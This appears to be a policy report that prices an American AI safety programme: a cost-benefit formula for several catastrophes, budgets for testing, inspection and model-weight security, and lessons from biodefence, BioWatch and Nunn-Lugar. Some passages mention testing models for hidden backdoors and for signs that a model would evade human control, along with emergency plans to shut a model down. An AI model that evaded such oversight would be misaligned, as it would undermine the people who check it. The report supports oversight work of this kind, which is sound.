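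Their rule uses two numbers for each catastrophe. The first, w, is the share of consumption that society would give up permanently to avert it if it averted nothing else. The second, t, is the share that averting it would actually cost. A third number, g, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and economists usually put it above 1. For each catastrophe:

B = (1 − w)^(1 − g) − 1

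K = (1 − t)^(1 − g) − 1

Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest score on this formula:

score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

The benefits add up while the costs multiply, so the costs eventually win.

Suppose there are three equal catastrophes and g is 2. Averting any one alone would be worth 20 percent of consumption and cost 15 percent, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

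| Catastrophes averted | 1 + sum of Bs | Product of (1 + K)s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| One | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.063 |
| Two | 1.50 | 1.38 | 1.084 |
| Three | 1.75 | 1.63 | 1.075 |

The best choice is to avert two of the three catastrophes. Once society has averted two, averting the third is worth only 14.3 percent of consumption, less than its cost of 15 percent. When the catastrophes differ, officials have to compare every combination, because the best set may leave out one that would be worth averting on its own.

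The effect almost disappears for small sums. If averting each catastrophe were worth 2 percent of consumption and cost 1.5 percent, averting the third would still be worth 1.9 percent, and society should avert all three. The budgets in the comparison of AI, nuclear war and pandemics add up to about $36 billion, or 0.1 percent of GDP, so a finance ministry can safely judge them separately. It would have to judge three programmes on the scale of Jones's baseline together.

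Deaths also have the opposite effect, because someone who survives an AI disaster can still die in a nuclear war. Protection from one is therefore worth more when the other is under control. Jones notes that his model can include other dangers by giving the future less weight. If people had a 20 percent chance of dying from AI in the next few years, preventing a later nuclear war would be worth about a fifth less to them. For risks of about 1 percent, the adjustment is trivial.

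### Invented effectiveness figures

Critics can fairly say that the most important number in all these calculations is made up. Jones calls his effectiveness figure plausible but offers no measurement. More elaborate models have the same weakness. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that one way of funding safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a milder scenario. Gan says these results come from a scenario built on risk judgments and are not estimates of real probabilities.

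Effectiveness can also fall over time, as Sytsma found for export controls.

Insurers could supply some of the estimates that cost-benefit analysis needs. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would improve estimates of what a disaster would cost, and comparing the work of several independent firms would show how widely honest estimates vary. It would be much less useful for estimating how far a given programme lowers the chance of a disaster.

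Using a range for effectiveness is better than leaving it out, because any budget implies some value for it. The United States spends about $0.3 billion a year on AI risk under the broad civilian count, or $3 billion over ten years. With 2 million expected deaths, that is the right amount only if effectiveness is about 0.00015. Doubling the budget would then lower the danger by roughly one part in 7,000 to 10,000. Officials who think the current budget is right should defend either that effectiveness estimate or a lower estimate of the danger.

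### The benefits of AI that safety might delay

Jones's model assumes that developers will build advanced AI anyway and that safety spending won't slow them down. If the spending does slow them down, the analysis should also count the harm from delay. AI might raise incomes and cure diseases, and the deaths of people waiting for a cure count as much as deaths in a disaster.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider how much existential risk a planner acting for all humanity would accept in exchange for much faster growth after AI takes over economic decisions. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and, if some risk remained, might prefer not to develop the technology. The exception is when extra wealth keeps adding to human satisfaction without limit.

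Jones's settings show why that exception matters. A remaining life of about 40 years is worth 180 years of current consumption, so one year of life is worth about 4.5. If satisfaction has a ceiling, as in his model, doubling everyone's consumption raises the value of a year to 5.0, and unlimited consumption raises it only to 5.5. A person would then accept at most a 10 percent chance of death for the doubling and 18 percent for unlimited wealth. If satisfaction instead grows with the logarithm of consumption, which has no ceiling, a hundredfold rise in consumption makes a year worth 9.1, and the same person would accept a 50 percent chance of death to get it.

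Nobody has lived with a hundred times today's consumption, so choosing between the two curves is partly guesswork. Either way, longer lives matter more than greater wealth. Jones found in earlier work that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. People who expect AI to cure most diseases therefore have a coherent reason to oppose long delays, even if they take the danger seriously.

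The objection applies much more to pauses than to testing, incident reporting or research. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries are competing for AI's benefits minus the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. On that view, a country that handles accidents well could get ahead of one that developed the best systems first, and some safety spending would pay for itself.

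### Who pays

The companies that build AI would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they have too little reason to prevent one. Competition makes this problem worse. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory reasons that the race will continue without it and that it may be safer than its rivals. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, industry insiders told Mills (2026) that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

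Jones suggests a tax on the chips that train AI models, with the revenue going to safety research. The $20 billion a year in the equal-effectiveness comparison is 5 percent of what the four big technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025. A tax on chips alone would need a higher rate to raise that much, since chips are only part of that spending. But the people who profit from the technology would pay it, rather than taxpayers in general.

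If companies contribute computing power instead of money, Gan shows that the loss depends on where they take it from. Taking it from customers gives them slower or scarcer services but leaves new models on schedule. Taking it from research on stronger models delays those models and their benefits. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers is the smaller loss if they would receive more than about 64 percent of a laboratory's computing once that research was finished. According to Gan, at least 73 percent of the computing costs in one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts were for uses other than serving paying customers. For a laboratory like that, slowing research is the smaller loss.

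Countries have the same problem as companies. Suppose a $100 billion programme would lower everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million per life saved, it would be worth $340 billion to Americans and $69 billion to the British. The United States would gain by paying for it alone, but Britain would not, even though the programme would avert about 800,000 deaths worldwide. A government that counts only its own citizens will spend too little and has a reason to wait for another to pay. Pandemics and nuclear war have this problem too, but American AI companies could also move their work abroad to avoid a national tax.

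## Pricing a programme

Parity by function is the only one of the three readings of parity that gives an official a list of things to buy. The official can list the jobs that governments already do for nuclear danger and pandemics, then use the cost of each to estimate the cost of its AI version. For AI, the jobs are testing, safety research, inspection and reporting, security for model weights, emergency response and dues to an international body. The figures below are annual US prices, and most depend heavily on an assumption about scale.

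### Testing

Testing has the firmest cost estimate, because the think tank IFP has priced the duties that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave to CAISI, as the federal testing centre was then called. IFP based its estimates on interviews with leading evaluation organisations and staffing at comparable bodies such as UK AISI. A limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. A full version would cost $84 million and cover every duty in the plan.

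| Part of the full version | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing expertise into government | $3.5m | Leading researchers, joint projects with military research agencies |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6m | Tests for weapons help, hidden backdoors and resistance to attack |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7m | Regular checks on all important models, work with intelligence agencies |
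| Sharing findings and setting standards | $10.2m | Briefings, international standards bodies, industry contacts |
| Everything else | $32.0m | Support staff, overheads, contracts, computing |
| **Total** | **$84.0m** | |

IFP calculates most of the remaining $32 million using fixed percentages. It adds 10 percent to the pay bill for overheads, then takes 10 percent of that total for outside contracts and 8 percent for computing. If the money for the four main duties is all staff pay, this gives about $6.5 million for overheads, $7 million for contracts and a little under $6 million for computing, which leaves about $13 million for managers and support staff.

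The price is in line with government figures. At IFP's $350,000 per employee, the full centre would have about 185 staff. Including contracts and computing, it would cost $454,000 per employee. NIST asked Congress for $16.05 million to add 34 positions to its AI work, or $472,000 per position.

The computing budget looks low. Testers have to try many set-ups to find out what a model can really do, and $6 million won't pay for much of that on the largest models. Companies can lend computing power, as Anthropic promised to do in June, but then the tester depends on the company it is testing. IFP also doesn't budget separately for secure places to test models with their safeguards switched off.

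Part of the $84 million would also promote American AI. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, beginning with the spread of AI through the American economy, and did not include loss of control. An official who wants the money spent on tests for that danger should get Congress to say so in the law or the spending bill.

### What Congress has offered

| Sum per year | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
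|---|---|---|
| $10m | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Still the working level under the stopgap law |
| $15m | House committee, fiscal 2027 | Proposed ceiling, includes a new grant programme |
| $20m | H.R. 9363 | Approved in committee, would only authorise spending |
| $27m or $28m | President's request, fiscal 2027 | Request |
| $100m | Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of H.R. 9363 | Amendment offered and withdrawn |
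| $850m | IFP, matching Britain's share of government spending | Illustration, and nearer $350m on corrected arithmetic |

The president's request is close to the price of IFP's limited centre. IFP gives the request as $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million. The extra million appears to be the inflation adjustment for NIST's whole AI line.

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress wouldn't have to spend it. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient", according to Roll Call, and offered an amendment for $100 million, which he withdrew because nobody yet knew the right amount. At a hearing in July, after OpenAI had disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, he again said the need was close to $100 million. FedScoop reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported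 the larger sum.

The appropriations committees have been less generous. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed "up to" $15 million for the centre, some of which would have to go to grants on hardware security and location checks for AI chips. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the November bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate sum for the centre. It also lists $414.2 million for the bureau that controls exports, $179 million more than in fiscal 2026. That increase is 18 times the centre's current appropriation.

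Congress hasn't settled any of this. Negotiators were still working on funding levels in mid-November, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The centre may have less money than it did a year ago, because the loan that brought its funding to $15 million a year covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026.

### Safety research

The low figure for research comes from *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. It proposes a fellowship at the National Science Foundation (NSF), one of the main federal funders of basic research, at about $40 million a year including grants. The money would support doctoral students and recent graduates, and pay other researchers to serve fixed terms handing out small grants quickly. Kraprayoon argues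 that companies will fix faults their customers notice but underinvest in questions with no early return, such as why models develop abilities nobody predicted.

The fellowship would cost less than half a percent of the NSF's $8.75 billion budget for fiscal 2026. The administration asked Congress to cut that budget to $3.96 billion. Committees in both chambers refused, but the House version would still cut it by 20 percent. The NSF's total budget may therefore matter more to AI safety research than the fellowship's price.

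The high price is based on the assumption that AI needs as much as the NNSA spends on nonproliferation research, which is $809 million a year. This is probably generous, since some of the NNSA money goes to developing physical detectors. It is also well above the roughly $480 million that three large philanthropic funders are giving in 2026.

### Inspection and reporting

The IAEA spends about $190,000 a year on each place it inspects. At that rate, inspecting 100 American laboratories and data centres would cost $19 million a year. This low version of the programme would also cover a small office to receive incident reports if inspectors visited somewhat fewer sites.

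The high estimate is based on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, which works out at about $10.3 million for each of the 94 US power reactors. If ten developers each released three major models a year, and each model needed as much oversight as a reactor, the total would be about $310 million a year. The true cost per reactor is lower, because the commission also oversees hospitals, fuel plants and other users of radioactive material. But a reactor changes little from year to year, while examiners of AI models would have to start again every few months.

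### Security of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, and nobody can take it back. The NNSA spends $1.25 billion a year on guards and physical security at its eight main sites, or about $156 million each. Protecting five leading AI developers to the same standard would cost about $780 million a year.

The cost of protecting model weights is the least reliable estimate in the budget. Warhead sites need fences and armed guards, while a thief after model weights would probably come through the network or bribe an employee. The low estimate assumes that companies pay for their own protection, as nuclear utilities do, and that the government writes the standards and stages mock break-ins. The government's part would cost $25 million at 2 percent of the NNSA's security costs, but the 2 percent is a guess.

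### Emergency response

The NNSA's counterterrorism and emergency teams cost $531 million, and the high version assumes the same amount for an AI equivalent. The low version assumes a tenth of that, or $53 million, because an AI team would need no aircraft or radiation equipment and could rely on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for much of the work. The team would plan and rehearse how to shut down a model, cut off the networks it was using and restore damaged services.

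That reliance on CISA is a weak point. According to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026), the administration wants to cut the agency by about $707 million, more than the high version would spend on AI response. If the government made that cut and then hired an AI team, it could end up less prepared than before.

### Dues

The United States pays 22 percent of the UN's regular budget. At that rate, it would pay $31 million a year towards a body the size of the test-ban organisation, which spends $139.3 million a year. An agency that inspected 500 large data centres at five times the IAEA's usual cost would need about $476 million, of which the United States would pay $105 million.

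### The totals

| Job | Low | Assumption | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | $26m | IFP's limited centre | $84m | IFP's full centre |
| Safety research | $40m | One NSF fellowship with grants | $809m | Equal to NNSA nonproliferation research |
| Inspection and reporting | $19m | 100 sites at the IAEA's average | $310m | 30 models a year, each costing as much as a reactor |
| Security of weights | $25m | Standards and mock attacks only | $780m | Five developers guarded like warhead sites |
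| Emergency response | $53m | A tenth of the NNSA's teams | $531m | Equal to the NNSA's teams |
| International dues | $31m | 22% of a test-ban organisation | $105m | 22% of a data-centre inspectorate |
| **Total** | **$194m** | | **$2,619m** | |

The high total is almost the same as the $2.65 billion the United States spends on preventing and responding to nuclear attack. The match doesn't independently support the total, because the research and response lines are taken directly from the nuclear account. Research and securing model weights make up three-fifths of the high total, so a challenge to it would best begin with those two items.

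The totals also roughly fit the rule of equal returns. If spending is a tenth as effective against AI risk as the economist Charles Jones assumed, the best budget under Toby Ord's estimate of the danger is about $2 billion a year, not far below the high version. Under the superforecasters' much smaller estimate of the chance of extinction, it is about $170 million a year, close to the low version. So even someone who thinks the danger is small and the spending not very effective could accept the low version.

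### Why other answers are so much larger

The low version is about a fiftieth of the $10 billion research programme in the break-even calculation, and the high version is about a quarter. One percent of American GDP, the level reached or passed in about two-thirds of Jones's simulation runs, is around $310 billion a year, or 1,600 times the low version.

The job-by-job budget pays for people who watch the technology, check companies' claims and respond when something fails. The number of developers, sites and models limits how many such people a government can use. The $10 billion would go to research on making AI systems trustworthy, which has no such limit. Spread over five years, it would come to $2 billion a year, which would fit inside the high version.

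Jones's method values lives without listing what the government would buy, so the GDP figure doesn't estimate what a programme would cost. At $454,000 per employee, $310 billion would hire about 680,000 people, and nobody thinks that many AI safety researchers are available. Most of the money would have to go on computing power, or on paying companies to move their computing from new models to safety work. Correcting the unit mismatch in Jones's model brings his simplest estimate down to $56 billion.

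Pandemics show a similar gap. Jones and two colleagues estimate that Americans would have given up 28 percent of a year's consumption, or about $6 trillion today, to avoid Covid-19. If one such pandemic happens each century, avoiding it is worth about $60 billion a year, roughly 14 times what the main federal preparedness programmes cost. Neglect may explain some of that gap, but much of it exists because no vaccine stockpile can remove the whole risk.

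### Who should pay

Fees from the nuclear industry cover 84 percent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. Congress decides how much the commission may spend, and the commission then bills licence holders, so an operator can't cut the budget of an inspector it dislikes. At the same rate, fees would cover $332 million of the high version's testing and inspection costs, or about $33 million from each of ten developers. But these fees are charged to licence holders, and Congress has not created a licence for AI.

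The companies should also be responsible for securing their model weights, which are their most valuable property. That gives them a strong reason to guard the weights, though perhaps not against a foreign intelligence service, so a legal standard would have to require that level of protection.

Research, emergency response and international dues benefit everyone, so general taxes are the natural way to fund them. With fees and company-funded security, taxpayers would owe about $1.5 billion a year in the high version. Jones's alternative is a tax on AI chips. If half of the $400 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta put into capital projects in 2025 went on chips, a tax of about 0.75 percent would raise the $1.5 billion. The tax would reach companies that never release their strongest models, which a fee on releases would miss. But it would also tax hospitals and weather forecasters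 that buy the same chips, and revenue would fall whenever the industry slowed.

Voluntary funding would be quicker to arrange. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a non-profit foundation through which companies and donors could pay for fellowships and joint projects at NIST. The CDC has had a similar foundation for decades. IFP accepts that Congress would still have to fund the centre's core work. Congress should do so because the foundation's donors would include companies whose models the centre tests.

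The White House may prefer to have the industry pay for and run the whole programme. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, may let leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The nuclear industry offers a good precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, reactor operators founded an institute that still inspects their plants at their expense. But that institute works alongside a federal regulator that can shut a plant down, and AI companies would have no such regulator.

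Commerce officials could also find some money without Congress. IFP points out about 70 percent of NIST's main research account, roughly $1.1 billion, is flexible. But the administration's request already cuts that account's laboratory programmes by $115 million, including $20 million from biotechnology, while AI gains $16 million. NIST also writes technical standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA, for which the House Appropriations Committee proposed up to $6 million. Moving that money to AI testing would weaken one of the few measures that biology specialists expect to work against AI-designed viruses. A better temporary source is the Commerce Department's fund for one-off expenses, which usually provides tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for secure test facilities, but not permanent staff.

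### If only a tenth arrives

A tenth of the cost of the high version is $262 million. That would pay for the entire low version and raise the testing centre to its full size, with $10 million left over. An official with that budget should spend it this way, because the low version covers all six jobs and the testing staff would be useful to the other five.

A tenth of the low version is $19 million, which is closer to what Congress is likely to provide. It would pay for about 40 people. About 10 should run an incident-reporting office. Another 25 should test models, mainly for dangerous abilities and signs that a model would evade human control. The rest should work with the other national institutes on shared tests and alerts.

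Research should wait, even though RAND, in its assessment for the US government, put research first where evidence is weak. Another $19 million would add about 4 percent to what the three philanthropic funders already give. Donors cannot require a company to report an accident, however. That takes a law, which would cost the Treasury almost nothing. Guarding model weights can also wait, because a law could make companies pay for it. Delaying the emergency team is the riskiest choice on the list and is defensible only if Congress rejects the cuts to CISA.

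### A middle-sized country

Only some of these costs are lower for smaller countries. Canada, with about 41 million people, has 12 percent of the American population but faces the same AI models.

| Job | Cost per year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | $10m | 22 staff at $454,000 each |
| Safety research | $5m | 12% of the American low version |
| Inspection and reporting | $2m | 10 sites at the IAEA's average |
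| Security of weights | $3m | 12% of the American low version |
| Emergency response | $6m | 12% of the American low version |
| International dues | $3.5m | About 2.5% of a test-ban organisation |
| **Total** | **$29.5m** | |

This programme would cost roughly four times as much as Canada's institute, which costs about $7 million a year. It comes to about 72 cents per person, more than the 57 cents for the American low version, because a small country can't run a useful testing team with 12 percent of the American staff.

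Pooling money would help countries more than increasing their own budgets. Four countries that each put $10 million into one testing institute would have $40 million, more than the $26 million that IFP thinks the United States needs for a limited centre. Each country would still need a few experts of its own to test models in its languages and on its power grid and hospitals. None of them can buy early access to American models, which depends on the developers and on a framework in Washington whose terms are still secret.

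## How fast build-ups go wrong

Congress gives CAISSI, the American testing centre, $10 million a year. The low version of an AI safety programme would cost $194 million, about 19 times as much. The federal government has increased spending that sharply before. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, infecting 22 people and killing five. That year the government gave states and large cities about $50 million to prepare for bioterrorism. After the letters the sum rose almost twentyfold, according to *Bioterrorism* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

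### The anthrax surge

Federal spending on preventing and defending against biological weapons rose from $1.3 billion in fiscal 2001 to $5.0 billion in fiscal 2002, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington think tank. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts cumulative civilian spending at $72.1 billion by the end of fiscal 2013.

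Some of what this money bought has lasted. Mauroni (2026), who worked on weapons of mass destruction at the Pentagon in 2001, recalls in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* that the CDC had no emergency operations centre at the time. The government had no equivalent of today's register of laboratories that hold dangerous germs, and no protocol for cleaning a contaminated public building.

Sell and Watson found that about four-fifths of the money went to programmes with aims besides biodefence, such as preparing hospitals for any disaster. That was fortunate, because the expected attacks never came and better-prepared hospitals are useful anyway. Hummel (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, notes that terrorists after 2001 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality.

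The surge largely missed prevention, which received less than 2 percent of the money in the years up to fiscal 2008. The money also arrived faster than the states could spend it. The CDC handed out about $918 million in 2002, and *HHS Bioterrorism Preparedness Programs* reports that states made progress but fell short of that year's goals. When the grant period ended in August 2003, states and cities had spent only 56 percent of the 2002 money, and one had spent 4 percent. States and cities blamed hiring freezes, a shortage of qualified applicants, rules that slowed purchasing, and long computer upgrades.

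Unspent money at the end of the year was therefore the early sign, but officials misread it. The health department cited the unspent balances when it diverted about $55 million from a later round of grants. States objected that they had already signed contracts for much of the money and reported that less than a sixth remained uncommitted, though auditors could vouch for the figures from only 18 of the 54 recipients. A year later, states and cities had spent 85 percent of the money. An overseer should check what an agency has committed as well as what it has spent, and worry mainly about money not yet tied to a contract or hire.

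### BioWatch

President George W. Bush announced BioWatch, a network to detect germ attacks on cities, in January 2003. Within 80 days the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had air samplers in 20 metropolitan areas, and the network later expanded to more than 30. About 600 units draw air through filters, which technicians collect by hand and take to public health laboratories. The laboratories copy any DNA on the filters and look for genetic markers of five germs. If one marker matches, they test for several others and declare an alert only if those match too. The process takes 12 to 36 hours.

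From 2003 to 2014 the laboratories declared 149 alerts, none of which involved an attack or a threat to public health. Harmless relatives of the germ that causes tularemia set off some of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). DHS officials had denied that these were false positives, arguing that the system had detected something.

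The error rate was low. If all 600 units had run every day for those 12 years, they would have produced about 2.6 million filters, with one false alarm for every 17,600. But attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms. Seth Foldy, a physician who served on an expert panel that reviewed BioWatch, defended the trade-off in Scientific American's *U.S. Bioterror Detection Program Comes Under Scrutiny*, arguing that making the system less sensitive could mean missing a real attack.

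The auditors' main complaint was that nobody could say what BioWatch could detect. DHS claimed it would catch an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that the department had never worked out how sensitive the system needed to be to do that. Testers can't release live anthrax in a city, so they used harmless substitutes and sealed chambers, and no study combined those results with computer models of an attack. The office's chief scientist said, "You can't claim it works," according to MPR News' *U.S. bioterrorism detection program is unreliable, report finds* (2015).

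By then BioWatch had cost well over $1 billion. The Los Angeles Times (2012) had put the total at about $1 billion three years earlier, and the yearly budget had grown from $85 million in fiscal 2007 to roughly $115 million in fiscal 2013. DHS also wanted an automated replacement. In 2012 the GAO reported that the department had spent $104 million on it and expected to spend another $5.7 billion by fiscal 2028. The GAO told DHS to reconsider whether it needed the replacement, and to look again at the alternatives, before continuing. DHS did so, decided that the benefits didn't justify the cost, and cancelled the replacement in April 2014.

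*Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, 2026) explains that the original system survived because DHS couldn't properly test the improved versions that companies offered, Congress held back money for upgrades, and nobody wanted to close a system that might one day detect a real attack, because "then where would the blame fall?" *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 23 years after the first samplers went up, the department was planning "large investments" in biosurveillance, including sites for testing and evaluation.

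The rush in 2003 was defensible, since officials feared another attack within months. The failure was that 12 years later they still hadn't written a test standard for the equipment. An overseer can easily spot a missing standard, because it takes no technical knowledge to ask what result would count as failing.

### Why Nunn-Lugar worked

The Nunn-Lugar programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, began in November 1991 as the Soviet Union collapsed. Congress authorised $400 million from the defence budget to help the successor states guard, move and destroy their weapons. Some members objected that this was foreign aid and would free Russian money for new weapons. By fiscal 2012 Congress had appropriated over $13 billion across the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the State Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction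 Assistance*. That equals about two months of American spending on nuclear forces in 2026, or perhaps four months after adjusting for inflation.

DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that ran much of the work, gives the results.

| | Existing around 1994 | Dealt with by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
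| Long-range land missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |

According to DTRA, the programme also improved security at 24 nuclear weapons storage sites, moved more than 600 shipments of warheads to safer places or to be destroyed, and found civilian work for over 22,000 former weapons scientists.

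Russia would have scrapped some of these weapons without help, because arms treaties required it and many were old. The counts therefore overstate what the money achieved, but they are still far better evidence than anyone has for BioWatch. Dismantling the weapons was a limited, physical job, engineers already knew how to cut up a missile, and the weapons' owners could let the Americans in.

Publishing the counts also helped, because Congress could see what it was buying even when the results were disappointing. Lugar (2005), in *Nunn-Lugar deactivated more than 300 nuclear warheads in 2004*, reported 312 warheads deactivated in 2004 and 6,564 in total. Anyone could later calculate that the pace had fallen to about 125 a year between 2004 and 2013, and ask why.

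Anyone who looked only at unspent money would probably have closed the programme early. Spending picked up only in the mid-1990s, because American agencies argued over policy and the United States had to negotiate a legal agreement with each country before spending anything there. The programme also depended on the consent of host countries, and Russia ended most of the cooperation within two years of the 2013 scorecard.

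### Pandemic money

Funding for outbreaks tends to come late and end early. In December 2014 Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds for Ebola. Sixteen months later officials moved $589 million, most of it left over from Ebola, to fight Zika because Congress hadn't yet approved any money for it.

Covid-19 followed the same course on a larger scale. In March 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, on top of about $11 billion in ordinary biodefence spending, according to OMB (2023), the White House budget office. Congress didn't approve the request, and in June 2023 it took back about $27 billion in unspent Covid money as part of a deal on the national debt. In March 2025 the health department moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in Covid-era grants, most of them to state and local health departments, though a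 court blocked the cuts in states that sued. That August the department ended nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that reached the public first in 2020.

Some of this decline was reasonable, since a country doesn't need to keep paying for mass testing after the emergency ends. But the ordinary budget also falls. By fiscal 2024, the CDC's preparedness grants to states were less than half their 2002 level after inflation, and the administration now wants to cut BARDA's budget.

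Unfilled posts are an early sign of this cycle. A health department can't easily offer an epidemiologist a long-term job on a two-year grant, so good candidates have reason to look elsewhere. Overseers can ask how many posts are vacant and how many depend on temporary funding.

Project BioShield shows a partial remedy. Congress set aside $5.6 billion in advance for the ten years from fiscal 2004, so drug makers could expect a buyer for products that take years to develop. After that money ran out, BioShield had to compete for funds each year. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) now estimates five years of needs, but Congress doesn't have to fund them.

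### The signs in AI

All four signs are already visible in American work on AI risk.

| Sign | Question for an AI testing body | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money unspent | How much has it committed, and to what? | NIST committed $38.2m of its $51m for AI in fiscal 2025 |
| No test standard | What result would delay a release? | Officials set the threshold in secret, and it covers only hacking skill |
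| Posts unfilled | How many technical posts are vacant? | CAISSI's acting director also runs NIST |
| No published results | When did it last publish a test? | CAISSI has stopped publishing its safety reports |

NIST carried its uncommitted money into the next year, but the delay suggests that a large sum would take time to use. Suppose a testing centre has 40 staff and can grow by half each year without lowering its standards. It would have 60 people in the first year, 90 in the second, 135 in the third and about 185 in the fourth, which is the size of the full centre that IFP priced. At $454,000 per employee, those four years would cost $213 million. If Congress voted $84 million every year, it would provide $336 million, and the centre would either leave $123 million unspent or waste part of it. Congress could avoid this by voting a rising sum for several years at once.

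Pay makes hiring harder than it was for biodefence. Most federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000 a year, and the leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times that. Short terms of service, which the White House science director favours, would bring in people who couldn't afford a government career. Short terms would also make the centre depend on staff who expect to return to the companies they test, so it would need rules on what staff may work on before and after their service.

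Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an October commentary, argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise. The clearest example is the cybersecurity agency CISA, which gained AI duties under the president's June order but has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. It also faces a proposed $707 million cut, though a more detailed budget document shows a cut of only about $360 million, and nobody has explained the difference.

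Congress may reject either figure. The year before, the White House sought a cut of about $490 million, and after lawmakers resisted, the proposals fell to between $130 million and $300 million. The administration says it wants CISA to return to its core mission and drop work on misinformation. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, replied that the agency spent $2 million on such work in 2023, Government Executive reports. That is about 0.3 percent of the latest proposed cut.

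CISA may also inherit BioWatch. DHS has closed the office that ran it and dispersed the staff, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026). AFCEA, an association for defence communications specialists, reports that the fiscal 2027 request would re-establish that office inside CISA. A shrinking agency would then be responsible for defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks and for running a germ detector that auditors couldn't confirm works.

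Companies can also refuse AI testers access, a problem BioWatch's managers didn't have. In September, Anthropic withheld its newest model from UK AISI. Spending figures won't reveal this problem, since a testing body can hire well and still have nothing to test. Overseers could ask it to publish the share of major models it tested before release, how many days it had with each, and how much of its computing power came from the companies it was testing. If its budget rises while the first two numbers fall, the extra money isn't improving oversight.

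### Secrecy and military control

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons could encourage officials to manage AI the same way. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. Secrecy kept designs from rivals, but it also hid harm done to the public. In December 1949, operators at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington state deliberately released radioactive iodine as an experiment, and people living downwind didn't learn of it until 1986.

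American AI policy has already moved some way in this direction, with classified tests and secret rules for companies. Rasser (2026) argues that the government needs options between inaction and a shutdown like the one in June (*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Secrecy makes such a shutdown hard to challenge because outsiders can't judge the evidence behind it.

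Some secrecy is warranted, however. Publishing a working method for getting past a model's safeguards would help attackers before the company could fix the weakness. If DHS had known the smallest release that BioWatch could detect, it would have been foolish to publish the number. Officials who test whether a model can help design a virus also need somewhere private to discuss the details.

Military involvement isn't always a problem. The Pentagon at first paid for Nunn-Lugar and ran much of it, and it still published the program's scorecard. From fiscal 1997, the Energy and State Departments took over the budgets for work that relied on their expertise, while the Pentagon kept control of its own projects. A similar division would let the NSA test models for hacking skill while a civilian body tests for loss of control, about which a spy agency has no special knowledge.

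The difficulty is deciding what to withhold. A good guide is the auditors' report on BioWatch, in which they disclosed that the department had set no performance standard without revealing how to evade the sensors. An AI testing body could likewise publish which models it examined, whether each met the standard and what the company did next, while keeping the test questions and any working attack secret.
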